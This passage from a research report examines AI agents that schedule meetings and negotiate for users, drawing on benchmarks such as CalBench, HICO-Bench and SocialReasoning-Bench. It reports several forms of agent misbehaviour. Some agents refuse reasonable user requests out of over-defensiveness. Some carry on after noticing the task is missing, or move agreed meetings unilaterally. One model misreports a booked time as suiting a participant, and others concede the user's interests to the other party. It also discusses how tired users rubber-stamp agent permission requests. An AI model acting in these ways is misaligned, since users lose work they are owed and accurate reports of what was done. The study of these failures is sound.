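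When Gulati and colleagues let models choose when to ask the user, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh because every task had something missing, though an agent could complete some of them anyway. All these models are now several versions old.

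An agent that asks at the very start will miss many gaps, because they only become visible once it has looked around. In HiL-Bench, Claude found 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could read only the task. Ana's agent can largely avoid this problem by reading her calendar and message threads first, which commits her to nothing, and asking her before it writes to anyone. Her answer about Dev will be much less useful if it comes after the agent has offered Chloe Thursday.

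Training can improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask more relevant questions and resolve more information gaps, and the improvement carried over between software and database tasks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were prompted but not trained either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method rewards a question when the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, and also rewards the model for asking only when the request is ambiguous. A model trained in *Asking What Matters* (2026) matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

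TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that Anthropic's Claude asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, which is also encouraging. But complexity is a poor guide to when Ana's agent should ask, because it may need to ask even about a very simple task like moving Dev's meeting.

### Confidence the agent can act on

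The expected-utility rule works only if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that when it is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose Ana's agent is 95% sure about something involving a client, but is right only 80% of the time in such cases. It will act, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.92. But at 80% accuracy, the value of acting is 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, compared with 0.6 for asking. For the movable errand, acting is still the better choice despite the same overconfidence, with a value of 0.7.

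Calibration errors therefore matter most where mistakes do the most harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and agents should hand over tasks, cites several studies in which models were overconfident even when wrong. HiL-Bench's results are consistent with this, although it recorded what models did, not how sure they were. In some failures, the model held a wrong belief and never noticed a gap in what it knew, while in others it recognised its uncertainty and made the error anyway.

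Better calibration wouldn't fix that last kind of failure. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) shows an extreme case. The researchers stopped agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let them continue or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol continued in 81% of responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science lab and 95% in an online shop. It could sometimes have guessed the goal from the earlier steps, which were still visible. But in some responses, the models explicitly noted that the task was missing and then carried on.

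Calibration is harder to measure for problems like Ana's. A missing database definition has one right answer, which the benchmark's designers wrote down. But whether Ana would want to move Dev again may depend on how the agent asks her, and her answer might be different on Friday.

### Approval fatigue

A cautious designer could make the agent ask before every step. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that book services for a user, such an agent can complete every task but interrupts the user several times in each one. The simulated user always gives a complete answer, but real users get tired of answering, especially when the agent asks for permission to do something routine rather than for a fact it lacks.

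In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for when users of Claude Code, its programming agent, "stop paying close attention to what they're approving." Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but this doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is stronger evidence. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Fatigue lowered the refusal rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

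Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it allowed. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason than Ana to be careful. Even so, a tired user's approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic has since announced that the check will replace individual approvals by default in most Claude apps.

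Such a check would be harder to design for Ana's agent. Anthropic's version flags actions that are destructive, can't be undone or reach outside the user's own systems. Every email to Chloe meets the last two conditions, so this check would block them all, and an assistant that can't send email is not much use. A better check would have to tell a harmless message from a tactless one, which takes social judgement that the agent may lack.

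Asking less often, about larger decisions, may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. Plans probably deserve more objections, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole difference. But Ana would find it easier to judge a single question about the whole arrangement ("Move Dev to Friday, then offer Chloe Thursday?") than three separate requests to edit a calendar and send two messages.

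People can also grant approval for only some tasks. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work unsupervised on all his own code, but checks what it does when it reviews a colleague's. Similarly, Ana could let her agent handle her own errands unsupervised, but check anything that affects Dev.

A standing permission lets an agent interrupt the user even less, provided the user actually gave it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tests this with pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's reply. In one pair, an assistant offers to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. One user agrees, and the other changes the subject. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The agent should accept straight away for the first user but ask the second, who never agreed to the offer.

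### Norms the agent doesn't know about

The expected-utility rule can fail completely when the agent is unaware of a norm. If Ana's agent doesn't know that a third postponement is worse than a first, it will overestimate the chance that she wants Dev's meeting moved. It will also underestimate the harm of moving it by mistake, which lowers the threshold for acting. Both errors make the agent more likely to move the meeting without asking, and it can't detect either one from the calculation.

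*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to incomplete requests into three groups: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the problem. The user can correct a stated assumption if she sees it before the message goes out. If the agent doesn't notice the problem, she doesn't get that chance, and training the agent to ask when it's unsure won't help because it isn't unsure.

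Tomašev and colleagues describe the problem with a term from management theory, the *zone of indifference*, which is the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. They want agents to recognise when a request that breaks no rule is still ambiguous enough to check with a person. That is the right goal, but it requires awareness that the agent lacks here. It is easier to apply their suggestion that actions which can't be undone, such as sending an email, need stricter authority than ones that can, such as drafting it. An agent doesn't need to know anything about Dev to tell that sending an email is irreversible.

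A designer can therefore add stop hooks that don't require social understanding, such as one that triggers on any change to another person's plans. These hooks will also stop many harmless actions, and if Ana gets too many approval requests, she will start approving them without reading them. Prompting the agent to look for a hidden norm, as in LoSoNA, would also help with some models.

When the agent asks Ana, ordinary software could add the number of earlier moves and her last message to Dev to the question, even if the agent doesn't understand why they matter. Unlike the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench, Ana can then reply, "No, I promised Dev," which tells the agent something it didn't know to ask about.

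## Reaching a plan when each person holds private information

Ana can tell her agent about her promise to Dev, but she doesn't know what Ben and Chloe would have to give up to be free at a particular hour. The agent has to learn that from them or their agents. Even an agent that understands Ana perfectly can make a plan that fails because Ben had a constraint nobody asked about or Chloe left the conversation with a different time in mind.

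### Two people and one hidden fact

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with HICO-Bench, a set of 180 everyday two-person scenarios. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch at ten the next morning. Both know that Maya is due to present and that Leo may replace her only if she can't attend, but only Maya knows whether she can.

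Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, in this case Maya's availability, and no plan is right in both. If Leo offers to take over in both versions, he fails one of them.

Language models play both people. After the conversation, each model separately fills in a form with the plan it thinks they agreed on. A program checks *feasibility*, which requires that the two forms match and the plan meets both people's private conditions. In some scenarios, the correct entry is that no plan works or that somebody else has to approve the request. Another language model then checks *integrity*, or whether the conversation supports the plan. It looks for uncorrected factual errors, exchanges that repeat without progress, forms that contradict what the two people said, and text from the form that appears in the conversation. A conversation succeeds only if it passes both checks.

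Kang and colleagues ran 13 models on 240 test tasks each, always with the small model Qwen3-8B as the partner. The table shows five of those models. Its last column is a language model's rating, on SOTOPIA's scale, of how well the character achieved its goal.

| Model | Feasible | Supported by the conversation | Both | Goal rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% | 7.47 |
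| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% | 9.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 9.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 9.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 9.54 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its success rate is 30 points lower. Across all 13 models, 36% of the conversations rated 8 or higher failed at least one check. The figure was 17% for Gemini and 70% for Qwen3-8B. A conversation that reads well is therefore weak evidence that the plan will work. One likely reason is that the rating covers only the tested character's goal, while the plan has to suit both people.

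The two forms must match, so a mistake by Qwen3-8B can make a conversation fail even if the stronger model handled it well. The scores therefore measure how well each model coordinates with a weak partner. This is still useful, since Chloe's agent may be worse than Ana's.

The success rates also depend on how strict the integrity judge is. A second model judged 240 of the conversations again and agreed with the first on 90% of them, but it passed 40%, while the first had passed 30%. Two human experts who reviewed 48 conversations agreed with the program on every plan and with the judge on 82% of the conversations.

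Hidden facts account for only part of the difficulty. In a smaller test with Qwen3-8B, the two sides reached a feasible plan in 10% of tasks when they couldn't talk and in 60% when they could. When Kang and colleagues gave both sides all the private facts and let them talk, the rate rose to only 73%. Stronger models may do much better, but they were not included in this test.

Scheduling was the hardest type of task for Qwen3-8B. It succeeded in 10% of tasks that required a shared time slot, and in only one of the 40 in which two people had to book the same equipment at different times. In one of the equipment tasks, Finley and Harper told each other when they could use a shared table. Their periods were four minutes apart, but Qwen3-8B, playing Finley, said they overlapped, and Harper accepted this. Both still entered correct bookings, so the plan passed the first check and failed the second.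 Such errors matter because people often have only the email thread to rely on. If Ana's agent emails Chloe one time and enters another in the calendar, Chloe will turn up at the time in the email.

### Crediting the turn that made the plan fit

Kang and colleagues also used the paired versions for training. Their method, PaCPO, faces the same problem as PEARL: the result arrives at the end, and the training has to work out which earlier steps helped. After each of the model's turns, PaCPO asks it, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. A program then checks that tentative plan against both versions of the scenario and gives the turn a score:

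score = 0.25 × *own* + 0.10 × (*own* − *other*)

Here *own* is 1 if the tentative plan fits the version it came from, and *other* is 1 if the tentative plan from the other version would also fit here. The second term counts only after the model has access to the hidden fact in both conversations. The reward for each turn before the last is the increase in the score since the previous turn. The final turn's reward is the overall result minus the total reward from earlier turns. The overall result is 1 if the conversation passes both checks.

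Suppose Leo starts by assuming that he will present, and Maya then tells him whether she can attend.

| Turn | Reward if Maya can't attend | Reward if Maya can attend |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's first turn, when he plans to present in both versions | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leo's second turn, after Maya's answer, when his plan is right in both | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| The final form | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Leo gets some early reward for a lucky guess only in the first version. Across both versions, most of the early reward comes at the turn when his plan starts to depend on what Maya told him. Early rewards don't change the total, so a model can't earn more by collecting them and then failing to reach a plan.

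Training with PaCPO raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 20.4% (49 tasks) to 28.3% (68 tasks). GRPO, a widely used method that rewards only the final result, reached 26.3% (63 tasks). With one training run per method, a difference of five tasks is weak evidence that the paired versions helped. Shuffling PaCPO's credits among the turns also gave 26.3%, which fits the researchers' explanation but is weak evidence for the same reason. The results show more clearly that a small model can learn from checked outcomes, though the gain is small compared with the gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had no such training.

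### Scheduling as a shared optimisation problem

In a larger group, several plans may be feasible, and they differ in who has to give way. Computer scientists describe this as a *distributed constraint optimisation problem*. *GDBA Revisited* (2025) defines it by four sets: the agents, the variables they control, the values each variable can take, and cost functions that attach a cost to combinations of values. The aim is to choose values that

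minimise *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ

where each *f* is one of the cost functions. For a meeting, each agent controls a variable for the time it will enter in its own user's calendar. One cost function makes it prohibitively expensive for these times to differ, and others give the cost to each person of clearing a slot. *On Population-Based Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2020) lets one agent control several variables, as an agent with several meetings to arrange must. The problem is distributed because no agent can see all the cost functions.

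Suppose Ben and Chloe are willing to move some of their appointments, which opens two more slots. Each slot has a score for each person, from 0 if the hour is free to 3 if the appointment in it is very hard to move.

| | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 (Dev's meeting) | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Friday has the lowest total inconvenience. Ana's agent can't see that from her calendar, and if it considers only the hours that Ben and Chloe have free, it will choose Thursday. If it proposes the slots in order and asks only whether each is possible, everyone will say yes to Wednesday. To identify Friday as the best choice, it needs to learn how inconvenient each slot would be for the others.

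Many tests of scheduling agents leave out the burden of clearing time for a meeting. In *MASBench* (2026), the agents have to find 20 minutes when everyone is free, so no one has to move anything. *Terrarium* (2025) awards a point for each attendee who prefers the chosen hour, but doesn't account for the burden of clearing it.

### How CalBench works

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures that burden directly. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one after another, each involving three of the agents. A slot may be free or hold an errand, an earlier meeting or a commitment that nobody can move. In half of the 90 tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1. In the other half, the penalty is 1, 2 or 3, but the agents are shown these values as 1, 10 and 100 because models in early trials treated 1, 2 and 3 as much the same.

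Every meeting goes through four phases:

1. *Talk.* The three agents exchange messages. They can also contact agents who aren't invited, for example to ask about moving an earlier meeting.
2. *Voluntary moves.* An outside agent that somebody contacted may move its own copy of an earlier meeting to help.
3. *Decisions.* Each of the three agents separately submits one booking and any moves needed to make room for it, with a short reason for each move.
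4. *Validation.* A program checks that all three booked the same slot and that earlier meetings still match across everyone's calendars.

The second phase involves Dev's agent. Ana's agent can't move their meeting successfully unless Dev's agent moves it to the same new time. Zou and colleagues catalogued failures in an earlier set of 504 games and found 74 cases of an agent moving an agreed meeting without coordinating with the other participants.

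To judge the results, a solver that can see every calendar finds the cheapest complete plan. With five meetings and 16 slots there are 524,160 ways to assign the meetings, which is an easy search for a computer with all the information. The researchers then calculate each agent's *excess cost*:

excess cost = max(0, actual cost − cost in the cheapest plan)

Their fairness measure starts from the same difference, but keeps negative values. If *e* is an agent's actual cost minus its cost in the cheapest plan, then

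unevenness = |*e* − the group's average *e*|

The table applies both measures to Ana's case and averages them over the three people.

| Plan | Costs to Ana, Ben and Chloe | Excess cost | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Thursday | 3, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Friday | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Thursday, the values of *e* are 3, −2 and 0, and their average is 1/3. They differ from that average by 2.67, 2.33 and 0.33, which gives an unevenness of 1.78.

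The fairness measure captures how evenly people share the departure from the plan with the smallest total loss, which explains the odd scores in the other two rows. On Wednesday everyone gives up the same amount, yet the plan counts as uneven. On Friday only Ben gives anything up, yet the plan gets a perfect score because it also has the smallest total loss. Someone whose appointments are always the easiest to move could therefore give way every week without affecting the measure.

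The third measure is privacy loss, which Zou and colleagues calculate from how much an agent learns about another's calendar. At the start of a round, the observer is assumed to think each slot equally likely to be busy or free, a belief of 0.5. For every slot, the measure takes the distance between the final belief and that starting point:

privacy loss = sum over slots of |final belief − 0.5|

If Ben's agent becomes certain that Ana is busy on Thursday and 80% sure that she is free on Friday, the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. People can't agree on Friday without revealing that Friday is possible, so some loss is unavoidable, and the researchers subtract a fixed allowance for it from the language models' totals. The measure treats all slots alike, whereas under contextual integrity the acceptability of a disclosure would depend on whether it suits the relationship between Ana and Ben.

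Language models don't report beliefs as probabilities, so the researchers asked each model after every round how its view of the others' slots had changed. They counted only changes in the right direction. They consider this a lower bound on the real loss, partly because a separate model that read the messages found more than twice as much loss. But only 53% of the reported changes were in the right direction, and random changes would be right about half the time, so the measure may also count many lucky guesses.

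### What the models achieved

Seven models playing in mixed teams scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings when all errands cost the same, and between 77% and 84% when costs varied. The table compares the varied-cost results with those of four simple programs that exchange fixed types of message instead of free text.

| Method | What the agents share | Meetings placed | Excess cost | Unevenness |
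|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| DSM, open setting | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 99% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 63% | 3.64 | 1.38 |
| DSM, private setting | Scores for up to two slots at a time | 49% | 2.08 | 1.87 |
| Seven language models | Free text | 77–84% | 0.24–1.49 | 0.63–1.38 |

IMAP works the same way as Ana's table. One agent asks the other two for the cost of each slot, adds up the answers and picks the lowest total. This simple procedure did better than the language models, but the comparison is uneven. The models' instructions told them to describe difficulty only in words and forbade them from sharing their cost functions, which IMAP shares. The models still scheduled more meetings than SD-MAP, which also keeps costs private.

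The excess costs need similar care because they cover only the meetings that the agents placed, so an agent that fails to place difficult meetings avoids their costs. Even among agents that placed all their meetings, 26% had higher costs than in the cheapest plan. Success rates for individual models are also hard to interpret, since one teammate's mistake can ruin a meeting for all three. These models are several versions behind the best ones now available.

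Models that sent more messages did not reliably find lower-cost plans. When costs were equal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the most messages per placed meeting (3.46) and had an excess cost of 0.26, while DeepSeek V4 Pro sent 3.21 and had the lowest excess cost, 0.18. When costs varied, Llama 4 Maverick sent the fewest messages and had the lowest excess cost. The content of the messages presumably mattered more than their number.

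*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) reaches a compatible result by letting a listening agent interrupt the speaker. In its scheduling test, a traveller had to arrange meetings with two other agents, taking travel time into account. When a small Llama model was only told in a prompt that it could interrupt, it did so too early and had to make up for this later. The agents generated 31% more text and succeeded less often. If Ana's agent stops Chloe's after "Friday works", for example, it may miss the words "but only if we finish by half past". After the model was trained on which interruptions had helped, the agents generated 23% less text than with no interruptions and succeeded at least as often.

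In CalBench, the agent that opened the discussion lost about a quarter more privacy than the others (4.71 slots against 3.78), probably because it had to suggest times before it knew anything about anyone else. Its excess cost was no different from theirs. Ana's agent will usually open the discussion, because the person who wants the meeting tends to write first.

### Who gives way

GPT-5.4 Mini had the most uneven burdens in CalBench's varied-cost games, at 1.38, while the other six models ranged from 0.63 to 0.96. Zou and colleagues looked for an explanation in its messages and found that it proposed slots and reported its availability about as often as the other models. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others, so its teammates had little idea how costly its available slots were.

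GPT-5.4 Mini also had by far the highest excess cost, 1.49. This measure counts only the cost to an agent's own user above that of the lowest-cost plan, so the burden fell largely on the user GPT-5.4 Mini represented. If Ana's agent tells the others that she "can do Thursday" without adding that it would be difficult, they have no reason to look for another day. Renting raises the same concern, that some people could end up with worse schedules just because their agents represent them badly.

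The link between silence and unfairness is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one model. The keyword search used to count mentions of cost missed more than a third of them in a check, although that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest privacy loss and the most even burdens, so an agent doesn't have to reveal much to be treated fairly. For example, saying "Thursday is possible but awkward" reveals little, and it may be enough to get Ben to offer Friday.

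Once people know each other's burdens, they still have to decide what counts as a fair plan. Minimising the total burden leads to Friday, while minimising the largest individual burden leads to Wednesday, when nobody's burden exceeds 1. Renting lists a third standard, the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains together. If the meeting is worth 4 to each person, Friday scores 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 and Wednesday scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Friday still scores higher, but by less than it would if Ben's burden were ignored.

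None of these standards takes earlier meetings into account. Suppose Ben has already given up 3 points' worth of other appointments this month. An agent that tries to keep the largest running total as low as possible would now choose Thursday. Ana and Ben would then both have a total of 3, whereas Wednesday would bring Ben's to 4 and Friday to 5.

But Thursday looks fair only because Dev isn't in the table. If each move adds 2 to Dev's burden, the first two have brought it to 4 and a third would bring it to 6. Wednesday then has the lowest maximum burden, at 4. A group can share burdens evenly among the people in a meeting by passing them on to people outside it.

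SD-MAP's rule for replacing earlier meetings has this effect. In the version Zou and colleagues tested, a new meeting may displace an old one if the old one has fewer other participants. Dev's meeting has one participant besides Ana, and the meeting with Ben and Chloe has two, so Dev would lose the slot every time. The rule makes sense if the aim is to reschedule as few people as possible, but it would gradually displace every one-to-one meeting in Ana's calendar.

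### One agent for several users

So far each person has had a separate agent. A team might instead share one assistant, which then takes instructions from Ana, Ben and Dev at the same time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the shared assistant's task as choosing the action that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

where *U* is how well the action serves each user and *w* is that user's weight. The assistant must also obey rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. The difficult part in an office would be choosing the weights, and the study's tests set these in advance.

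In the first test, users with authority levels from 1 to 10 give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive might want to halt work on a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. The assistant should follow the person with more authority and still carry out any requests that don't conflict. Among 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro was best at choosing which instructions to follow, with an F1 score of 97.3 out of 100. Models were also worse at carrying out instructions when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol met 86.8% of the requirements in those cases, compared with 94.2% when users agreed.

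Yang and colleagues then gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and explained in the prompt that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models tested this way did just as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on job titles to judge authority. If Dev were in charge of preparing the board presentation, a model that does this might still let Ben decide when to rehearse.

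Meetings were harder. The assistant had to find a time that suited every required attendee, and the best model, GLM-5.3, did so in 80.1% of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when people gave their full availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask for some of it. Success also fell as groups grew. In one failed conversation, a participant, Rupert, said he could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 2:00 because of critical system maintenance. Llama-3-70B, an old model, acknowledged the maintenance and told him it had found a time that suited him too, but it booked the meeting for 10:30.

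In the most useful comparison, a single organiser replaced the separate participants and answered for all of them from the same calendars. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models tested. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of several people is the main difficulty, more so than finding missing information. But the organiser may also have given clearer answers than several simulated people who haggle, and changing the model that played those people shifted success rates by 3 to 28 points. Either way, an agent could reduce the problem by writing down each person's latest answer and checking a proposed time against that list before announcing it.

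A shared assistant must also keep some information from some of its own users. In a test where only some people were entitled to a piece of information, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked it, but gave it to only 60% of the people who were allowed to have it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the information to nearly everyone entitled to it, but its privacy score dropped from 99% to 78% between the first and last replies of a conversation. Ana might reasonably hesitate to tell such an assistant why she is meeting Dev.

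The study uses a fixed ranking of users to mark answers, and Yang and colleagues warn against copying the ranking. They note that an assistant that simply follows seniority could reinforce existing imbalances of power. A team could instead give each person the final say over particular matters and a way to contest the assistant's decisions.

### Honest answers and costs in numbers

CalBench assumes that agents report their situation truthfully. Suppose that the true cost to Ana of moving Dev's meeting is only 1, not the 3 in her table, so Thursday has the lowest total. If her agent still claims that the cost is 3, the group chooses Friday, and Ben gives up something worth 2 so that Ana can avoid a cost of 1. Ben's agent has no way to check the cost that Ana's agent reports.

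Economists have designed payments that remove the incentive to exaggerate. Under the *Clarke tax*, which Renting mentions, each person pays the extra cost their answer imposes on the others. Ben and Chloe alone would choose Thursday, which costs them nothing. If Ana's answer changes the choice to Friday, she pays the 2 that this costs Ben. Exaggerating would save her 1 but make her pay 2, so she does better to tell the truth. But colleagues don't pay each other for meeting times, and Renting reports that such schemes have worked only under simplified conditions that don't hold in practice. CalBench's two DSM programs use a related points system, but its language models don't.

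The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) covers versions of the problem with non-cooperative agents, uncertain information or costs that differ between agents. An agent acting for Ana has to handle all three. HICO-Bench gives each character a card with a definite budget, time window or limit of authority, but a real person may not have decided on a limit before someone asks.

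Numbers also leave out part of what people care about. In Renting's example, Dan will attend a meeting only if Erin does. No cost per time slot can express this, because it depends on another person's decision. CalBench assigns each participant a cost of 1 whenever an earlier meeting moves, so moving Dev's meeting would add 1 for Ana and 1 for Dev, whether it was the first move or the third. Under this scoring, Thursday and Friday would tie for the lowest total cost.

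Finally, everybody in these tests either has an agent or answers promptly when asked. Renting predicts a transition period in which some people have agents and others don't, and in which people reply less often and more slowly than software. If Ben's and Chloe's agents settle on Thursday within seconds while Dev is in another meeting, Dev's objection will arrive after the others have booked the hour.

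## Pressing the user's interest and yielding to others

In CalBench, Zou and colleagues asked agents to keep the disruption to a whole group low, but Ana's agent works for Ana. If Ben's agent asks for an hour she would hate, hers can accept, refuse or suggest another time, and it has to judge how hard to push before yielding. Researchers have built tests that reward an agent for pushing and trained models to score well on them, but they have made much less progress on when an agent should yield.

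### A test of standing up for the user

Microsoft Research published one such test, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, in May 2026. It has two parts, one about scheduling a meeting and one about buying a product. In the scheduling part, the tested agent manages its user's calendar for a single day, and another person's agent asks for a meeting. The tested agent receives a value between 0 and 1 for each slot, showing how much its user would like to meet then. The researchers set the requester's values by inverting the user's, so the slot the user likes best is the one the requester likes least.

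At least three slots, each with a different value to the user, are free in both calendars. The requester always starts by proposing a time when the user is busy. The two agents then have up to ten rounds to agree on another time.

The agent starts with the values, so it doesn't have to learn the user's priorities from past decisions. If it settles for a bad slot, it does so knowing those values.

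The first measure, *outcome optimality*, is the share of the available value that the agent secured for its user:

outcome optimality = (value of the agreed slot − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The score uses only the user's own values for the slots, and it counts only slots that are free in both calendars. Suppose the user, Ana, values three such slots at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The best slot scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the middle one scores (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.43.

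An agent can also do well by luck, if the requester offers a good slot. The second measure, *due diligence*, is therefore based on the steps the agent takes. The researchers wrote a simple program that chooses what they think a competent representative would do at each step. It gathers the relevant facts before acting, opens with a proposal that favours the user, and concedes only when it has no better options left. Due diligence is the share of the agent's steps that match the program's, so an agent that matches four steps out of five scores 0.8.

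Splitting both measures at 0.5 gives four types of result.

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or above | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

Ana's middle slot falls just short of a good outcome. If it were worth 0.6 to her instead of 0.5, it would score 0.57 and pass, even though the agent would have accepted her second choice of three either way.

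### What the models did

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The tested models booked almost every meeting, but their average outcome optimality in scheduling was below 0.5, meaning that on average they ended up closer to the requester's favourite slot than to the user's.

GPT-4.1's average covers conversations with very different results. In one, it proposed the user's favourite slot, refused a time that clashed with another meeting, and held out for the second-best slot. In another, it started just as well but gave in early. In a third, it accepted the requester's first proposal without checking the calendar, and double-booked the user.

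Telling the agents to consult every source and argue for the best possible result raised GPT-5.4's outcome optimality in scheduling by 0.21 but made hardly any difference to GPT-4.1's. The other two models fell in between. Some of the weakness therefore comes from agents that can push for a better result but don't unless told to.

The breakdown by type looks more favourable. All four models had robust results in more than half of the scheduling tasks, including 63% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini. Gemini's figure is hard to reconcile with an average below 0.5. If nine in ten of its results scored at least 0.5, its average was at least 0.45, and it could stay under 0.5 only if nearly all of those results were barely above the threshold. The two findings may come from different prompts. Either way, a model that handles 90% of its meetings well on both measures is doing much better than the headline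 about poor outcomes suggests.

The models did far worse at buying, where all four paid close to the highest price their user would accept. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks, while the other three negotiated diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got a bad price. When the researchers made the other side manipulative, most of the models rarely refused to deal with it in scheduling, and they got worse slots.

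Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, suggest that agents concede this readily because training teaches a model to help whoever it is talking to, and in a negotiation that person is the other party. In one of their examples, a woman selling a used car tells her agent that she wants at least $12,000. A buyer makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts it.

Li and Shi found that making agents more defensive also makes them less helpful to the user. They tested 13 models on tasks that included both pressure from the other party and ordinary requests from the user. Nine models failed the user in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, such as summarising the user's own notes. Neither a special prompt nor extra training solved this, because whatever made an agent leak less also made it refuse more.

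### Training an agent to hold out

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), another Microsoft team, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters directly on the outcome, using SocialRL, which they describe in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They trained it in six domains: two games about dividing items, two about haggling over a price, a negotiation over a job offer, and the scheduling task from SocialReasoning-Bench. For scheduling, the reward was the outcome optimality of the agreed slot, or zero if the agents failed to agree.

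| Model | Scheduling | Average of six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.301 | 0.389 |
| Small model, a separate version for each domain | 0.540 | 0.619 |
| Small model, one version trained on all six in turn | 0.742 | 0.627 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.573 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.702 | 0.708 |

The single trained version matched three much larger models on average, but not GPT-5.5. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 in scheduling, but by about as much as two evaluations of the same model differ, so the lead could be chance.

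The model trained on scheduling first, after which it scored 0.621 in a small validation test. Its scheduling score rose to 0.733 after it practised dividing camping supplies, then to 0.758 after another game about dividing books, hats and balls, with no further scheduling practice. So part of what it needed for scheduling was a general habit of not giving way too soon. However, a version trained only on scheduling got worse at haggling over second-hand goods (from 0.318 to 0.167) and at negotiating a job offer (from 0.479 to 0.311).

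Hua and colleagues also measured the effect of scheduling training by comparing the model with a version trained only for buying. The buying-only version booked a meeting in 92% of negotiations, but it got the user's best slot in only 16% and scored zero in 63%. After scheduling training, the model booked a meeting in 74%, got the best slot in 38% and scored zero in 35%.

A failed negotiation also scores zero, so these figures imply that the share of negotiations ending in the requester's favourite slot fell from about 55% to 9%. The share ending in the user's best slot rose by 22 points, the share ending in slots in between rose by 6, and the share ending with no meeting rose by 18.

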